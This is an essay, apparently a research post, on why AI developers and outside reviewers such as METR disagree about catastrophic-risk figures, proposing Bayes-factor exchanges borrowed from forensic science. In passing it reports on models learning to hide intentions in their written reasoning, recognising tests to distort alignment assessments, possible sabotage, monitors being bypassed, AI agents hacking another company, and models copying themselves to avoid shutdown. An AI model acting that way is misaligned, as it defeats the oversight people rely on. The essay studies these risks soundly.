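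METR also asked for more detail on five subjects, including training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. The reasoning is less useful as evidence if training penalises a model for what it writes there, because the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning whether or not its intentions have improved.

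Anthropic first told METR, in its checklist responses, that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that it may not have been. Anthropic revised parts of the risk report as a result, and later published information about the issue for Opus 4 and two newer models.

The correction strengthened one of METR's significant objections. Anthropic had argued that if Opus 4 had deceptive motives, signs of them would very probably have appeared somewhere in its behaviour or reasoning. METR thought a model might never write such motives down, especially after training pressure of this kind, and it cited Anthropic's private answers to show that some pressure had existed.

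A change like this can alter a risk figure substantially. Suppose the developer in the invented case counted a long record of innocent-looking reasoning as evidence of safety. A safe model would produce such a record 95% of the time, and the developer assumed a dangerous one would do so only 10% of the time, so the record divided the odds of danger by 9.5. If the developer then learns that training had rewarded innocent-looking reasoning and raises the 10% to 50%, the same record divides the odds by only 1.9, and the developer's risk figure rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

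If the reviewer had never counted the record, their figure stays at 2% and the gap shrinks from 20.4 to about 4.1. If they had counted it exactly as the developer did, their figure rises to about 9.3% and the gap stays at 20.4, even though both sides have learned that the risk is higher than they thought.

When METR first asked about training pressure, neither side had the evidence that led to the correction, and Anthropic had to look for it. Similarly, in August 2026, Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR when it came across the ones that its first search for cybersecurity incidents had missed. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

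A developer's private evidence can grow during a review. A reviewer who asks only for existing results will miss whatever the developer hasn't checked. It is better to ask how the developer knows that an important assumption is true, because the developer's staff may go back to the records to answer.

### The objection that outlasted private access

The other significant objection to Anthropic's reasoning in October 2025 concerned evaluation awareness. Anthropic relied heavily on its alignment assessment, and argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to have distorted the results because it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test might be simple enough for a model to learn to do without any written reasoning, so the results could be distorted even if Anthropic was right about complex tasks.

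This objection only slightly lowered METR's confidence that the risk was low, because METR was also reassured by its experience with earlier models and by Opus 4's very limited abilities, neither of which depended on the alignment assessment. The two sides therefore reached similar ratings while disagreeing about one of the main reasons for them. Their agreement was also fragile, because a more capable successor would remove part of METR's reason for accepting a low rating, even if it did equally well in the same tests.

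Five months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. By then METR had read two unredacted reports in full, and its main disagreement was again about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given the model's evaluation awareness.

METR marked several objections as resolved or reduced by its private correspondence with Anthropic, although one reply also raised doubts about other results. METR said the redacted material had little influence on its overall assessment. It thought Anthropic had mostly presented the evidence clearly, and that more analysis could improve the report in some places.

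The correspondence may have influenced reviewers more than the redacted passages did because developers redact what competitors or attackers could use, which needn't be what a reviewer most wants to know. A reply to a specific question is much more likely to affect a specific objection. A reviewer with limited time at a developer would probably learn more by asking ten good questions than by reading the redacted passages.

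Correspondence can't settle how often a dangerous model would pass an alignment assessment, because the developer's files don't contain the answer. Anthropic can show METR every result from every model it has tested, and the two can still disagree about what a different, dangerous model would have done. The invented developer and reviewer have this kind of disagreement if they put different values on the chance that a dangerous model would recognise the tests. Their disagreement would remain in the residual gap, which is the difference between their figures after each has seen the other's evidence.

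### Accepting a rating and rejecting the argument for it

The May 2026 review covered a different danger, that an Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. METR updated the review to account for changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the public text, but kept this conclusion.

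A reviewer who finds a developer's low figure inadequately supported still doesn't know why it is low. Anthropic might have had good evidence that it didn't cite, relied on a low prior that it never stated, or accepted a weak argument because it liked the conclusion. METR had seen some of Anthropic's internal material, which makes the first explanation somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out. The natural next step is to ask the developer what it would add if it had to make the case again.

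METR had much less material for its October 2026 review of Anthropic's chapter on misalignment, which Jurkovic and colleagues described as "relatively lightweight". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi headed an item on what appears to be this review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions.

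Reviewers could do much of the critical work with only a full written argument, as in the 2025 review. Raw data matters more when the argument depends on a quantity that only the developer can measure, as it did in the next review.

### When more access raised METR's concern

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement could matter more in practice than the agreement about the risk rating, because an early warning is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

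METR wrote this review as part of a much larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews.

Reviewers could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and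 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording accurately described the central estimate but did not show how close it was to 2. Suppose the estimate was 1.97, with a standard error of 0.2 (a figure invented here), and was as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that the true factor exceeded 2 would then be about 44%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high, which would make the chance smaller. Even so, a reader of the public sentence could easily have thought the chance was near zero.

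Unpublished data on Anthropic's newest models also changed how the trend looked, mainly by weakening one explanation of it. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at the released models could argue that ability had jumped once and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models made this hard to maintain. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times, a small change compared with the new estimate's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

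METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it wasn't confident about them. A reviewer who had stopped partway through the investigation might have published a different view.

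Even with full access, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible readings and that researchers on both sides were still very uncertain. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement published by ETV Bharat, that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. He thought the team should have expected it, because people with inside information had been saying publicly for some time that progress was speeding up. He argued that anyone who made a major update had previously made a mistake. In his view, METR gave too little weight to the insiders' statements and should not have needed to see their data.

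The stated view of a well-informed person is evidence, but a developer benefits commercially from a reputation for rapid progress, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. An outsider could reasonably discount such statements until someone independent had seen the figures. People who have read only the public version can still reasonably discount them, and Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of rapid acceleration who said the report "is missing too much".

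### How far the record can be trusted

The invented reviewer can't take a rule from these five reviews, such as that private evidence closes a third of a typical gap. METR's full 2025 review gives no rating from before its staff saw the private material, so nobody can calculate the material's effect by comparing two figures. Some of METR's staff had also commented informally on drafts before the official review began, so by the end METR was partly judging a report that its own criticism had improved.

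The five reviews are not independent, because they come mainly from one reviewer and one developer, and in May 2026 METR reused private information from an earlier review. Differences between them can't be attributed to access alone, because the models, the type of risk and the reviewing staff also changed. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring, but they were looking for weaknesses in one system, not reviewing a risk rating.

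Interviews add little to most of the record. METR held only one interview for the 2025 review. The roughly 15 interviews in the 2026 investigation covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance, but not the most sensitive topics.

The ratings are too vague to reveal small changes of mind. In the summary of its 2025 review, METR agrees with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is "low", but in the detailed assessment it calls the risk from internal use of Opus 4 "very low". The difference might reflect the narrower scope of the second statement, a slightly higher estimate than Anthropic's, or nothing. If METR's private estimate had halved or doubled during the two months it spent on the review, it might still have published the same words.

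## Asking each side to estimate again on the other's evidence

METR's 2025 review did not include a rating made before its staff saw Anthropic's private evidence. The hypothetical reviewer and developer can avoid this problem by each estimating the risk twice, first from published material alone and then after seeing all of the other side's evidence.

### The procedure

1. Both sides fix the event, the period, the model and the safeguards. They also fix the two hypotheses for judging evidence, here that the model will cause the catastrophe within the year and that it won't.
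2. Each side records a public-only estimate, meaning its risk figure given only what is published. A third party holds both figures until the end, and nobody opens any private evidence before both are in.
3. The two sides exchange evidence under whatever access arrangement they have agreed. The reviewer hands over its own unpublished tests too.
4. Each side separately records a full-evidence estimate, meaning its risk figure given the published record and both sides' private evidence. It also records the Bayes factor it gives the private evidence.
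5. The third party reveals all the figures, and the two sides compare them.

The hypotheses have to stay fixed because a party can make a result look stronger by changing the alternative it is compared with. A clean test result might be 50 times more likely from a safe model than from an openly hostile one, which would fail almost any test. The same result might be only twice as likely from a safe model as from one that quietly sabotages research. Crime laboratories face the same temptation, and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) tells them to choose hypotheses for their relevance to the case rather than to make the evidence look as strong as possible.

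Both sides should state their figures as odds or in the form "1 in 1,000", because a form that asks for whole percentages is too coarse for rare events. The developer at 0.1% would have to write 0 or 1, and the reviewer at 0.8% would have to write 1.

### The invented case

The reviewer has no private evidence yet, so the developer's full-evidence estimate is the 0.1% it has already stated. Suppose the other three figures come out like this:

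| | Public-only estimate | Full-evidence estimate | Private evidence divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 2% | 0.8% | 2.5 |
| Developer | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| Reviewer's odds ÷ developer's odds | 4.1 | 8.1 | |

The original gap of 20.4 has a natural logarithm of 3.01, and on that scale it splits into three parts that add up:

| Part of the gap | Factor | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
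| Private evidence, as the reviewer weighs it | 2.5 | 0.93 | 31% |
| Weighing the same evidence differently | 2.0 | 0.68 | 23% |
| Different starting points on public material | 4.1 | 1.40 | 46% |
| Total | 20.4 | 3.01 | 100% |

The reviewer's odds fell from 1:49 to 1:124, a drop of 0.93 in natural log odds. The developer's fell from 1:199 to 1:999, a drop of 1.61. The drops differ by 0.68. The remaining 1.40 of the gap between their final log odds was there before either side considered the private evidence, when their odds differed by a factor of 199/49.

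The residual gap is 8.1, less than half the original 20.4. But the two sides' estimates from public evidence alone were only 4.1 apart, so on a like-for-like comparison the private evidence widened the gap. Both sides lowered their estimates after seeing it, but the side that already thought the risk was lower did so by more.

The starting difference includes more than priors. The two sides may have started from different probabilities, read the published record differently, or leaned towards an answer that suited them. The exchange measures how large the starting difference is but doesn't show what caused it.

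### How the split depends on whose weights are used

The table uses the reviewer's drop of 0.93 to measure the effect of the evidence. If we use the developer's drop of 1.61 instead, the evidence accounts for 54% of the gap, the starting difference accounts for the other 46%, and differences in how the two sides weigh the evidence account for none of it. With correct arithmetic, the developer could therefore report that private evidence explained more than half of the disagreement, while the reviewer could report that it explained less than a third.

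Here the evidence explains between 31% and 54% of the gap. Publishing both shares is more useful than averaging them to 42%, which is only a convention and doesn't show which side weighed the evidence better. The width of the range shows how much the two sides disagree about what the tests mean.

The range disappears only if both sides state the same Bayes factor. If the reviewer came to agree that the evidence divides the odds by five, their figure would fall to 0.4%. The evidence would then explain 54% of the gap by either side's weights, and the remaining gap would equal the starting difference of 4.1.

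### A finding that only the reviewer has

Suppose that after the exchange the reviewer finds a way past one of the developer's monitoring systems and judges that this doubles the odds of catastrophe. The reviewer's figure rises from 0.8% to about 1.6%, and the gap widens from 8.1 to 16.1, this time because of private evidence that the reviewer holds.

The developer then sees the finding. If it accepts the factor of two, its odds go from 1 to 999 to 2 to 999, and its figure becomes about 0.2%. The gap returns to 8.1, and both sides think the risk is twice what they thought before. If the developer says the finding multiplies the odds by only 1.2, its figure becomes 0.12% and the gap is 13.4. The two sides can then discuss why one thinks the flaw matters so much more than the other.

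### Why experts should report Bayes factors

An expert's final figure combines what they found with what they believed beforehand, and only the finding gives other people new information. Suppose one developer started at 0.5% and its tests divided the odds by five, while another started at 0.02% and its tests multiplied the odds by five. Both developers now estimate 0.1%. A reviewer at 2% would go down to 0.4% if they accepted the first developer's factor, and up to 9.3% if they accepted the second's.

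The blog essay *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* shows how easily such factors combine. Jane and James each think there is a 20% chance that a coin is biased, in which case it lands heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times in private. Jane ends up 65% sure of the bias and James 39%. Jane's results were about 7.5 times as likely from a biased coin as from a fair one, and James's about 2.5 times. Multiplying these factors together and applying them to the shared starting odds of 1 to 4 gives 83%, whereas a listener who heard only the two percentages might guess a figure between them.

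Forensic science has made this kind of reporting a professional standard. A fibre examiner tells the court how much likelier the findings are under the prosecution's account than under the defence's. Forensic scientists call this number a likelihood ratio, which is the same as a Bayes factor. The examiner doesn't say how likely the defendant is to be guilty, because that also depends on witnesses, motives and alibis. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that the statistician Dennis Lindley laid the groundwork for this approach in 1977. In his scheme, the judge or jury multiplies their own prior odds by the expert's ratio to get the odds they should believe.

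The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that ENFSI wanted nearly sixty European laboratories to work this way, and that the institute itself had done so since 2010. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) makes a calculated ratio the preferred way to express the strength of evidence wherever there are enough data.

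An AI developer's evaluation team could do the same by reporting that its private results are, say, five times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Readers could then multiply their own prior odds that the model is safe by five.

### Difficulties that forensic science has met

A Bayes factor is less objective than it looks. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, point out that a hypothesis such as "guilty" usually covers several scenarios, and that the ratio depends on how much weight the expert gives each one. The hypothesis that a model is "dangerous" is just as broad, since it includes models that recognise when they are being tested and models that don't.

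Suppose the developer's private evidence is two passes on the earlier test with the 80% catch rate, and let w be the share of dangerous models that would recognise the test. Someone who puts w at 15% should divide the odds by 4.9, and someone who puts it at a third should divide them by 2.5. This disagreement about w would alone produce nearly all of the 0.68 in the invented split, without either side making a mistake.

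Lund and Iyer conclude that Bayesian theory gives nobody a reason to substitute an expert's ratio for their own, and that experts who report one should show how much it varies under explicit sets of assumptions. In the example, the two passes divide the odds by between 2.1 and 6.6 if w is between 10% and 40%. With no limits on w, the divisor can be anywhere from 0.9 to 22.6, and a divisor of 0.9 would be slight evidence of danger. In *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018), eleven forensic scientists and statisticians rejected the critique, saying that it came from a lack of understanding of the approach. Lund and Iyer's objection has less force inside the exchange, where each side sees the evidence and forms its own factor, but it applies fully to everyone outside, who would have to use someone else's.

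The numbers may also be inaccurate. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were and were off by 20 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, a test thought to miss 20% of dangerous models might miss 40%, and a pass would then divide the odds by about 2.4 instead of 4.75.

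The Forensic Science Regulator ties precision to data, so experts with good data give one or two significant figures and those with limited data give only an order of magnitude. Experts relying on experience alone use words instead of numbers and state that they are doing so. AI evaluators have at best limited data, from models that researchers trained to misbehave. By this standard, both the reviewer's 2.5 and the developer's 5 would be reported as "between 1 and 10", and the 23% of the gap that comes from the difference between them might be only imprecision.

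The regulator's verbal scale would not help with factors this small. It describes a ratio between 1 and 3 as no assistance in deciding between the two accounts, and a ratio between 3 and 10 as making the findings "slightly more probable" under one of them. The reviewer's factor of 2.5 would count as no assistance, yet it lowered their estimate from 2% to 0.8%. The regulator also forbids converting the words back into a number.

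Even a sound likelihood ratio may not have the intended effect. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how people respond to these ratios. In many of the studies, researchers asked participants for their odds before and after hearing the expert, then divided the later odds by the earlier to get the "effective likelihood ratio" each participant had used. It was nearly always much weaker than the one presented. Participants told that the evidence was a million times more likely under one account often changed their odds by a factor of less than ten.

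Explaining likelihood ratios hardly helped people update correctly. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed participants videos of testimony, some of which explained what the ratio meant. Of the participants who had not started at even odds, 7 of 232 updated correctly with the explanation and 2 of 272 without it. These counts leave out people who started at even odds because, for them, a correct answer looks the same as a common error.

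People commonly mistake the likelihood ratio for the odds of the conclusion. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy because in court it usually makes a defendant look guiltier. With rare catastrophes, it would exaggerate the danger. Someone who hears that the evidence is "five times as likely if the model is safe" and takes this to mean "five to one that the model is safe" would put the risk at about 17%, when the developer's own figure is 0.1%.

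Some of the apparent under-reaction may be sensible. Participants gave the same ratio less weight for shoe prints than for DNA, perhaps because they didn't believe a shoe print could be so conclusive. A board member who receives a factor of 20 from a developer and can't check it has a similar reason to adjust their estimate less. It is safer for the third party to do the multiplication and then ask anyone whose estimate differs from the product to explain why.

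### A developer can't forget its own results

In this procedure, the developer estimates the risk as if it had seen only published material. Its staff have known the test results for months, and the results will probably affect their estimate.

Suppose the developer would have said 1% before the tests but now remembers saying 0.5%. With the true starting point, the developer's drop is 2.31 instead of 1.61, and the starting difference is 0.70 instead of 1.40. On the reviewer's weights, the evidence still explains 31% of the gap, but weighing it differently explains 46% and the starting difference 23%. The memory error had swapped those last two shares, so the reviewer would have spent time debating priors when the larger disagreement was about the tests.

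The surest remedy is to record the estimate before the results exist. Forensic laboratories call this pre-assessment. Before examining anything, the expert lists the possible findings and writes down how probable each would be under each account. For the test with the 80% catch rate, a developer starting at 0.5% would write that a pass would lower its estimate to about 0.1% and a failure would raise it to about 7.4%. If the model then fails and the developer decides that the test was flawed, everyone can see that it changed its mind after seeing the result.

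A developer that has already tested its model can no longer do a pre-assessment. When a laboratory already has its results, ENFSI suggests having another practitioner make the assessment without seeing them. The developer could similarly use a blinded group of its own staff who have worked only from public material. People from unrelated teams or recent recruits might qualify, if they haven't heard the results informally.

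The blinded group should open the evidence and estimate again, because comparing its first estimate directly with the developer's official one would be a mistake. Morrison and colleagues question studies that take the "before" figure from one set of people and the "after" figure from another, since the two sets may differ in other ways. Suppose the blinded group estimates 1% before seeing the evidence and 0.3% after. The evidence divided its odds by 3.4, but the odds for the official 0.1% are lower by a further factor of 3.0. Comparing 1% directly with 0.1% would have attributed the whole tenfold difference to the evidence.

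Blinding a group that works for the developer can remove the effect of knowing the results, but not any effect of wanting the company to do well.

If nobody at the developer is still blind, a partial substitute is to ask people there to forecast each other's beliefs. The economic theory paper *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (Libgober, 2023) shows that these forecasts can reveal which prior people started from, whereas their current beliefs alone fit many possible priors. Suppose each engineer privately checks a safeguard and ends up either 75% or 25% sure that it will hold. If they all started at 50%, an engineer at 75% should expect about 63% of colleagues to be at 75% too. If they all started at 60%, the same engineer should expect about 77%.

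Libgober's method assumes that everyone started from the same prior and drew independent evidence of the same kind. Most of a developer's staff will have read the same test reports, so their evidence isn't independent. If their priors differed too, some combination of priors and evidence could explain any pattern of forecasts. The method is therefore probably better for checking the prior someone remembers than for replacing it.

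### Double counting, politeness and selective evidence

The reviewer may count some evidence twice. Suppose the private file holds two equally strong results that together divide the odds by 2.5, but the developer already summarised one of them in its published report. The reviewer's 2% already reflected that result, so the other should have lowered the estimate only to about 1.3%, not 0.8%. An index that marks each item as published or unpublished would prevent this.

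Related tests cause a subtler kind of double counting, which the Forensic Science Regulator warns about when experts combine findings. The remedy is to give each item of evidence a factor that accounts for the earlier ones. With the earlier 30% chance of recognition, a first pass on the 80% test divides the odds by 2.2, and a second pass divides them by only 1.3.

People who have spent weeks together may also move towards each other out of politeness. It helps to record their estimates separately and to compare the change in each person's odds with the likelihood ratio they stated. If the reviewer says that the evidence divides the odds by 2.5 but writes down 0.5%, their odds have fallen by a factor of 4.1. Something other than the evidence accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6. It may have been respect for the developer's judgement, which can be reasonable, but the reviewer should say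 so.

A stronger check is to split the reviewers at random into a group that sees the private evidence and a group that doesn't. Both groups attend the same meetings and hear the same figures. Suppose the group without access goes from 2% to 1.6%, dividing its odds by about 1.25, while the group with access divides its odds by 2.5. If the effects multiply, the private evidence accounts for a factor of about 2, and the meetings and figures account for the rest. The assignment has to be random because a developer that chose who gets access might pick the reviewers it expects to be persuaded.

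Small groups would make this estimate rough. With five reviewers in each group, and individual changes that typically vary by a factor of about 1.6, the 95% confidence interval for the factor of 2 would run from about 1 to about 4. Each group's estimates also have to be averaged separately, because averaging the two groups together would dilute the evidence that the design is meant to measure. Satopää showed that a simple average handles shared information well but gives too little weight to what only one forecaster knows.

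None of these checks helps if the developer has shown only its best results. The regulator similarly warns that a laboratory that receives only some of the material collected at a scene may have a biased sample. The index should therefore list every relevant test the developer ran, and the reviewer should choose which to open. If omitted tests would have cut the reviewer's factor from 2.5 to 1.5, the evidence would account for 13% of the invented gap instead of 31%.

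### Whether anyone has tried this on AI risk

No developer or reviewer appears to have published an exchange of this kind about AI risk, with both sides' figures from before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked worried and sceptical forecasters to estimate AI risk again after exchanging arguments, but that study was not about a developer's private test results.

METR could try part of the design without any new access. Its embedded team at Anthropic works in a silo, so METR already has one group with access and one without, although they weren't randomly assigned. The embedded team has already begun work on Anthropic's current models, but for the next model, members of both groups could write down a probability before the first private result arrives and another at the end.

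## When the gap remains after the evidence is shared

The invented reviewer still puts the risk at 0.8% and the developer at 0.1%, a difference of a factor of 8.1. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of that gap comes from their different starting points on the published record, and a third from reading the same private tests differently.

Some of the gap may also be noise, meaning variation in people's estimates unrelated to the model. Suppose each estimate typically varies by a factor of 1.5 from day to day, and these errors are independent. The ratio between two estimates would then typically be off by a factor of about 1.8, so noise alone would rarely produce an 8.1-fold gap. But the factor of 2.0 for reading the tests differently comes from four estimates, each side's before and after the exchange. Its typical error would be a factor of about 2.2, so the two sides may not disagree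 about the tests at all.

A reviewer can measure noise by asking several people on each side to use the same file to estimate the risk independently. This is worth doing before a long debate about what the tests mean.

### An eight-week attempt to close a larger gap

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with proven records of accurate prediction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

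The institute ran a smaller follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what divides them. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

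The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to say more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, had recommended many of this group.

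Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They debated on a forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a set of arguments for AI risk and could question experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

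| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. The gap narrowed by about 8% on a logarithmic scale, and the discussion may not account for all of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their figures, and three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI, which had grown after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

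The medians also don't show how much people disagreed with their own side. The sceptic with the highest estimate ended at 2%, close to the lowest concerned participant's 2.4%. That sceptic's odds were about 20,000 times those of the sceptic with the lowest estimate, a far wider gap than between the two medians. Treating "the sceptics" as holding a single prior would miss this, and a reviewer could make the same mistake with a developer's staff.

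Private evidence probably explains little of the gap. The participants exchanged published readings, arguments and forecasts, and the procedure gave neither side a laboratory's confidential data. One concerned participant declined to say in a "relatively public setting" how researchers might combine existing methods to reach superintelligence, but a few withheld details seem unlikely to account for a 208-fold difference in odds.

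Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did. A reader commenting on the institute's online summary found one exception, which was that the sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The omission matters because the sceptics' own leading argument had the same form, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Multiplying several probabilities gives a low number for either outcome, so a person's estimate depends heavily on which outcome they think needs explaining.

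Small shifts in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What the participants expected to change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's estimates of the risk. The institute turned the best into 33 quick forecasting questions and treated a few of them at greater length. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what risk they would assign if the answer were "yes".

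The strongest crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. Of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, 49 had some version of this question as their best crux. One pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, show how little even this question could do:

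| | Chance of a "yes" | Risk now | Risk after a "yes" | Risk after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A "yes" would widen their disagreement and a "no" would narrow it. The institute gave a "yes" a combined probability of about 22% and calculated that learning the answer would reduce their disagreement by 5.35% on average, or by less than 2% when measured in log odds. Most of the convergence would come from the concerned side becoming less worried after years without bad news.

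The next strongest crux was whether the computing power needed to match the best AI performance in some major field would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups thought this would be a bad sign, since it would suggest AI was improving itself.

The sceptics could not have expected a large change in their estimates. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance that new evidence will move them above 1%, because their possible future estimates have to average 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to a developer at 0.1%, so if the developer says that hardly anything it expects to learn would change its mind, the reason may be its low figure rather than stubbornness.

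Participants also disagreed about what the same event would mean. Both groups put the chance of a widely accepted theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030 at 5%. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their risk figure from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Ten participants said that world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Both groups were divided on this question. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

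One of the most informative questions for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. The median sceptic's estimate would not change, so this question was likely to widen the gap. A question that depends on the opinion of either side's own experts is therefore a poor crux for a reviewer and developer.

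Some of these answers were noisy. The institute asked the concerned group twice how worried they would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour on a fuller version of the question, so the same scenario went from seeming alarming to seeming mildly reassuring.

### Which cruxes have resolved, and the 2026 surveys

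Most of the cruxes have deadlines in 2030, so those can't be settled as "no" yet. No one appears to have declared either of the two strongest a "yes". The hack of Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models is relevant to the METR question, but breaking into another company's systems does not by itself show that a model could copy itself, support itself and resist shutdown.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). In a 2026 wave, the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts on a comparable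 question in 2022, so the usual order had reversed on near-term abilities.

The next wave ran from 19 May to 10 June. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters both thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. This doesn't mean that the 2023 gap has closed, because the LEAP experts are not the concerned group and an event can do major harm without coming close to ending civilisation.

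The definition of the outcome and the period covered had already made a large difference to the gap in 2023. Asked about a wider set of bad outcomes before 2100, including a halving of the population or a collapse in wellbeing, the median concerned participant said 35% and the median sceptic 7.6%, a 6.5-fold gap in odds. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%, a 1.6-fold gap. The sceptics expected many of the same bad outcomes, but later. A reviewer can test for this by asking a developer for its figure over ten years as well as one. If the gap shrinks over the longer period, the two sides disagree mainly about timing.

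### Lasting disagreement among economic forecasters

Economists have much better data on persistent disagreement, because they can compare many forecasters over many years. In *Why Do Forecasters Disagree?* (2010), Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann studied forecasts of US growth and inflation made up to two years ahead. Forecasters differed most at long horizons, where private information is worth little. If private information caused most of the disagreement, they should have differed most where it was useful. Individual forecasters also tended to stay above or below the average over time. Patton and Timmermann concluded that differences in information could not explain these patterns, and that the forecasters had different priors or different models of the economy.

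The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, since a developer's test results are far more private than anything an economic forecaster usually has. But a reviewer could look for the same pattern. If a developer's risk figures are well below reviewers' figures for every model, including those it has barely tested, it is probably not relying mainly on test results.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three sources of forecasting error. In its model, an event happens when a hidden quantity, made up of everything that bears on the event, is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of this quantity. Bias pushes the readings too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the readings' variation that follows the hidden quantity, and noise is the part that doesn't. The paper applies the model to four years of forecasting tournaments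 sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Training forecasters, putting them in teams and selecting the best ones each improved accuracy, partly by reducing noise.

This separation requires many forecasts on questions with known answers. Without the outcomes, it is impossible to tell whether a forecaster whose figures vary a lot from question to question is well informed or merely erratic, or whether a consistently low forecaster is biased or right.

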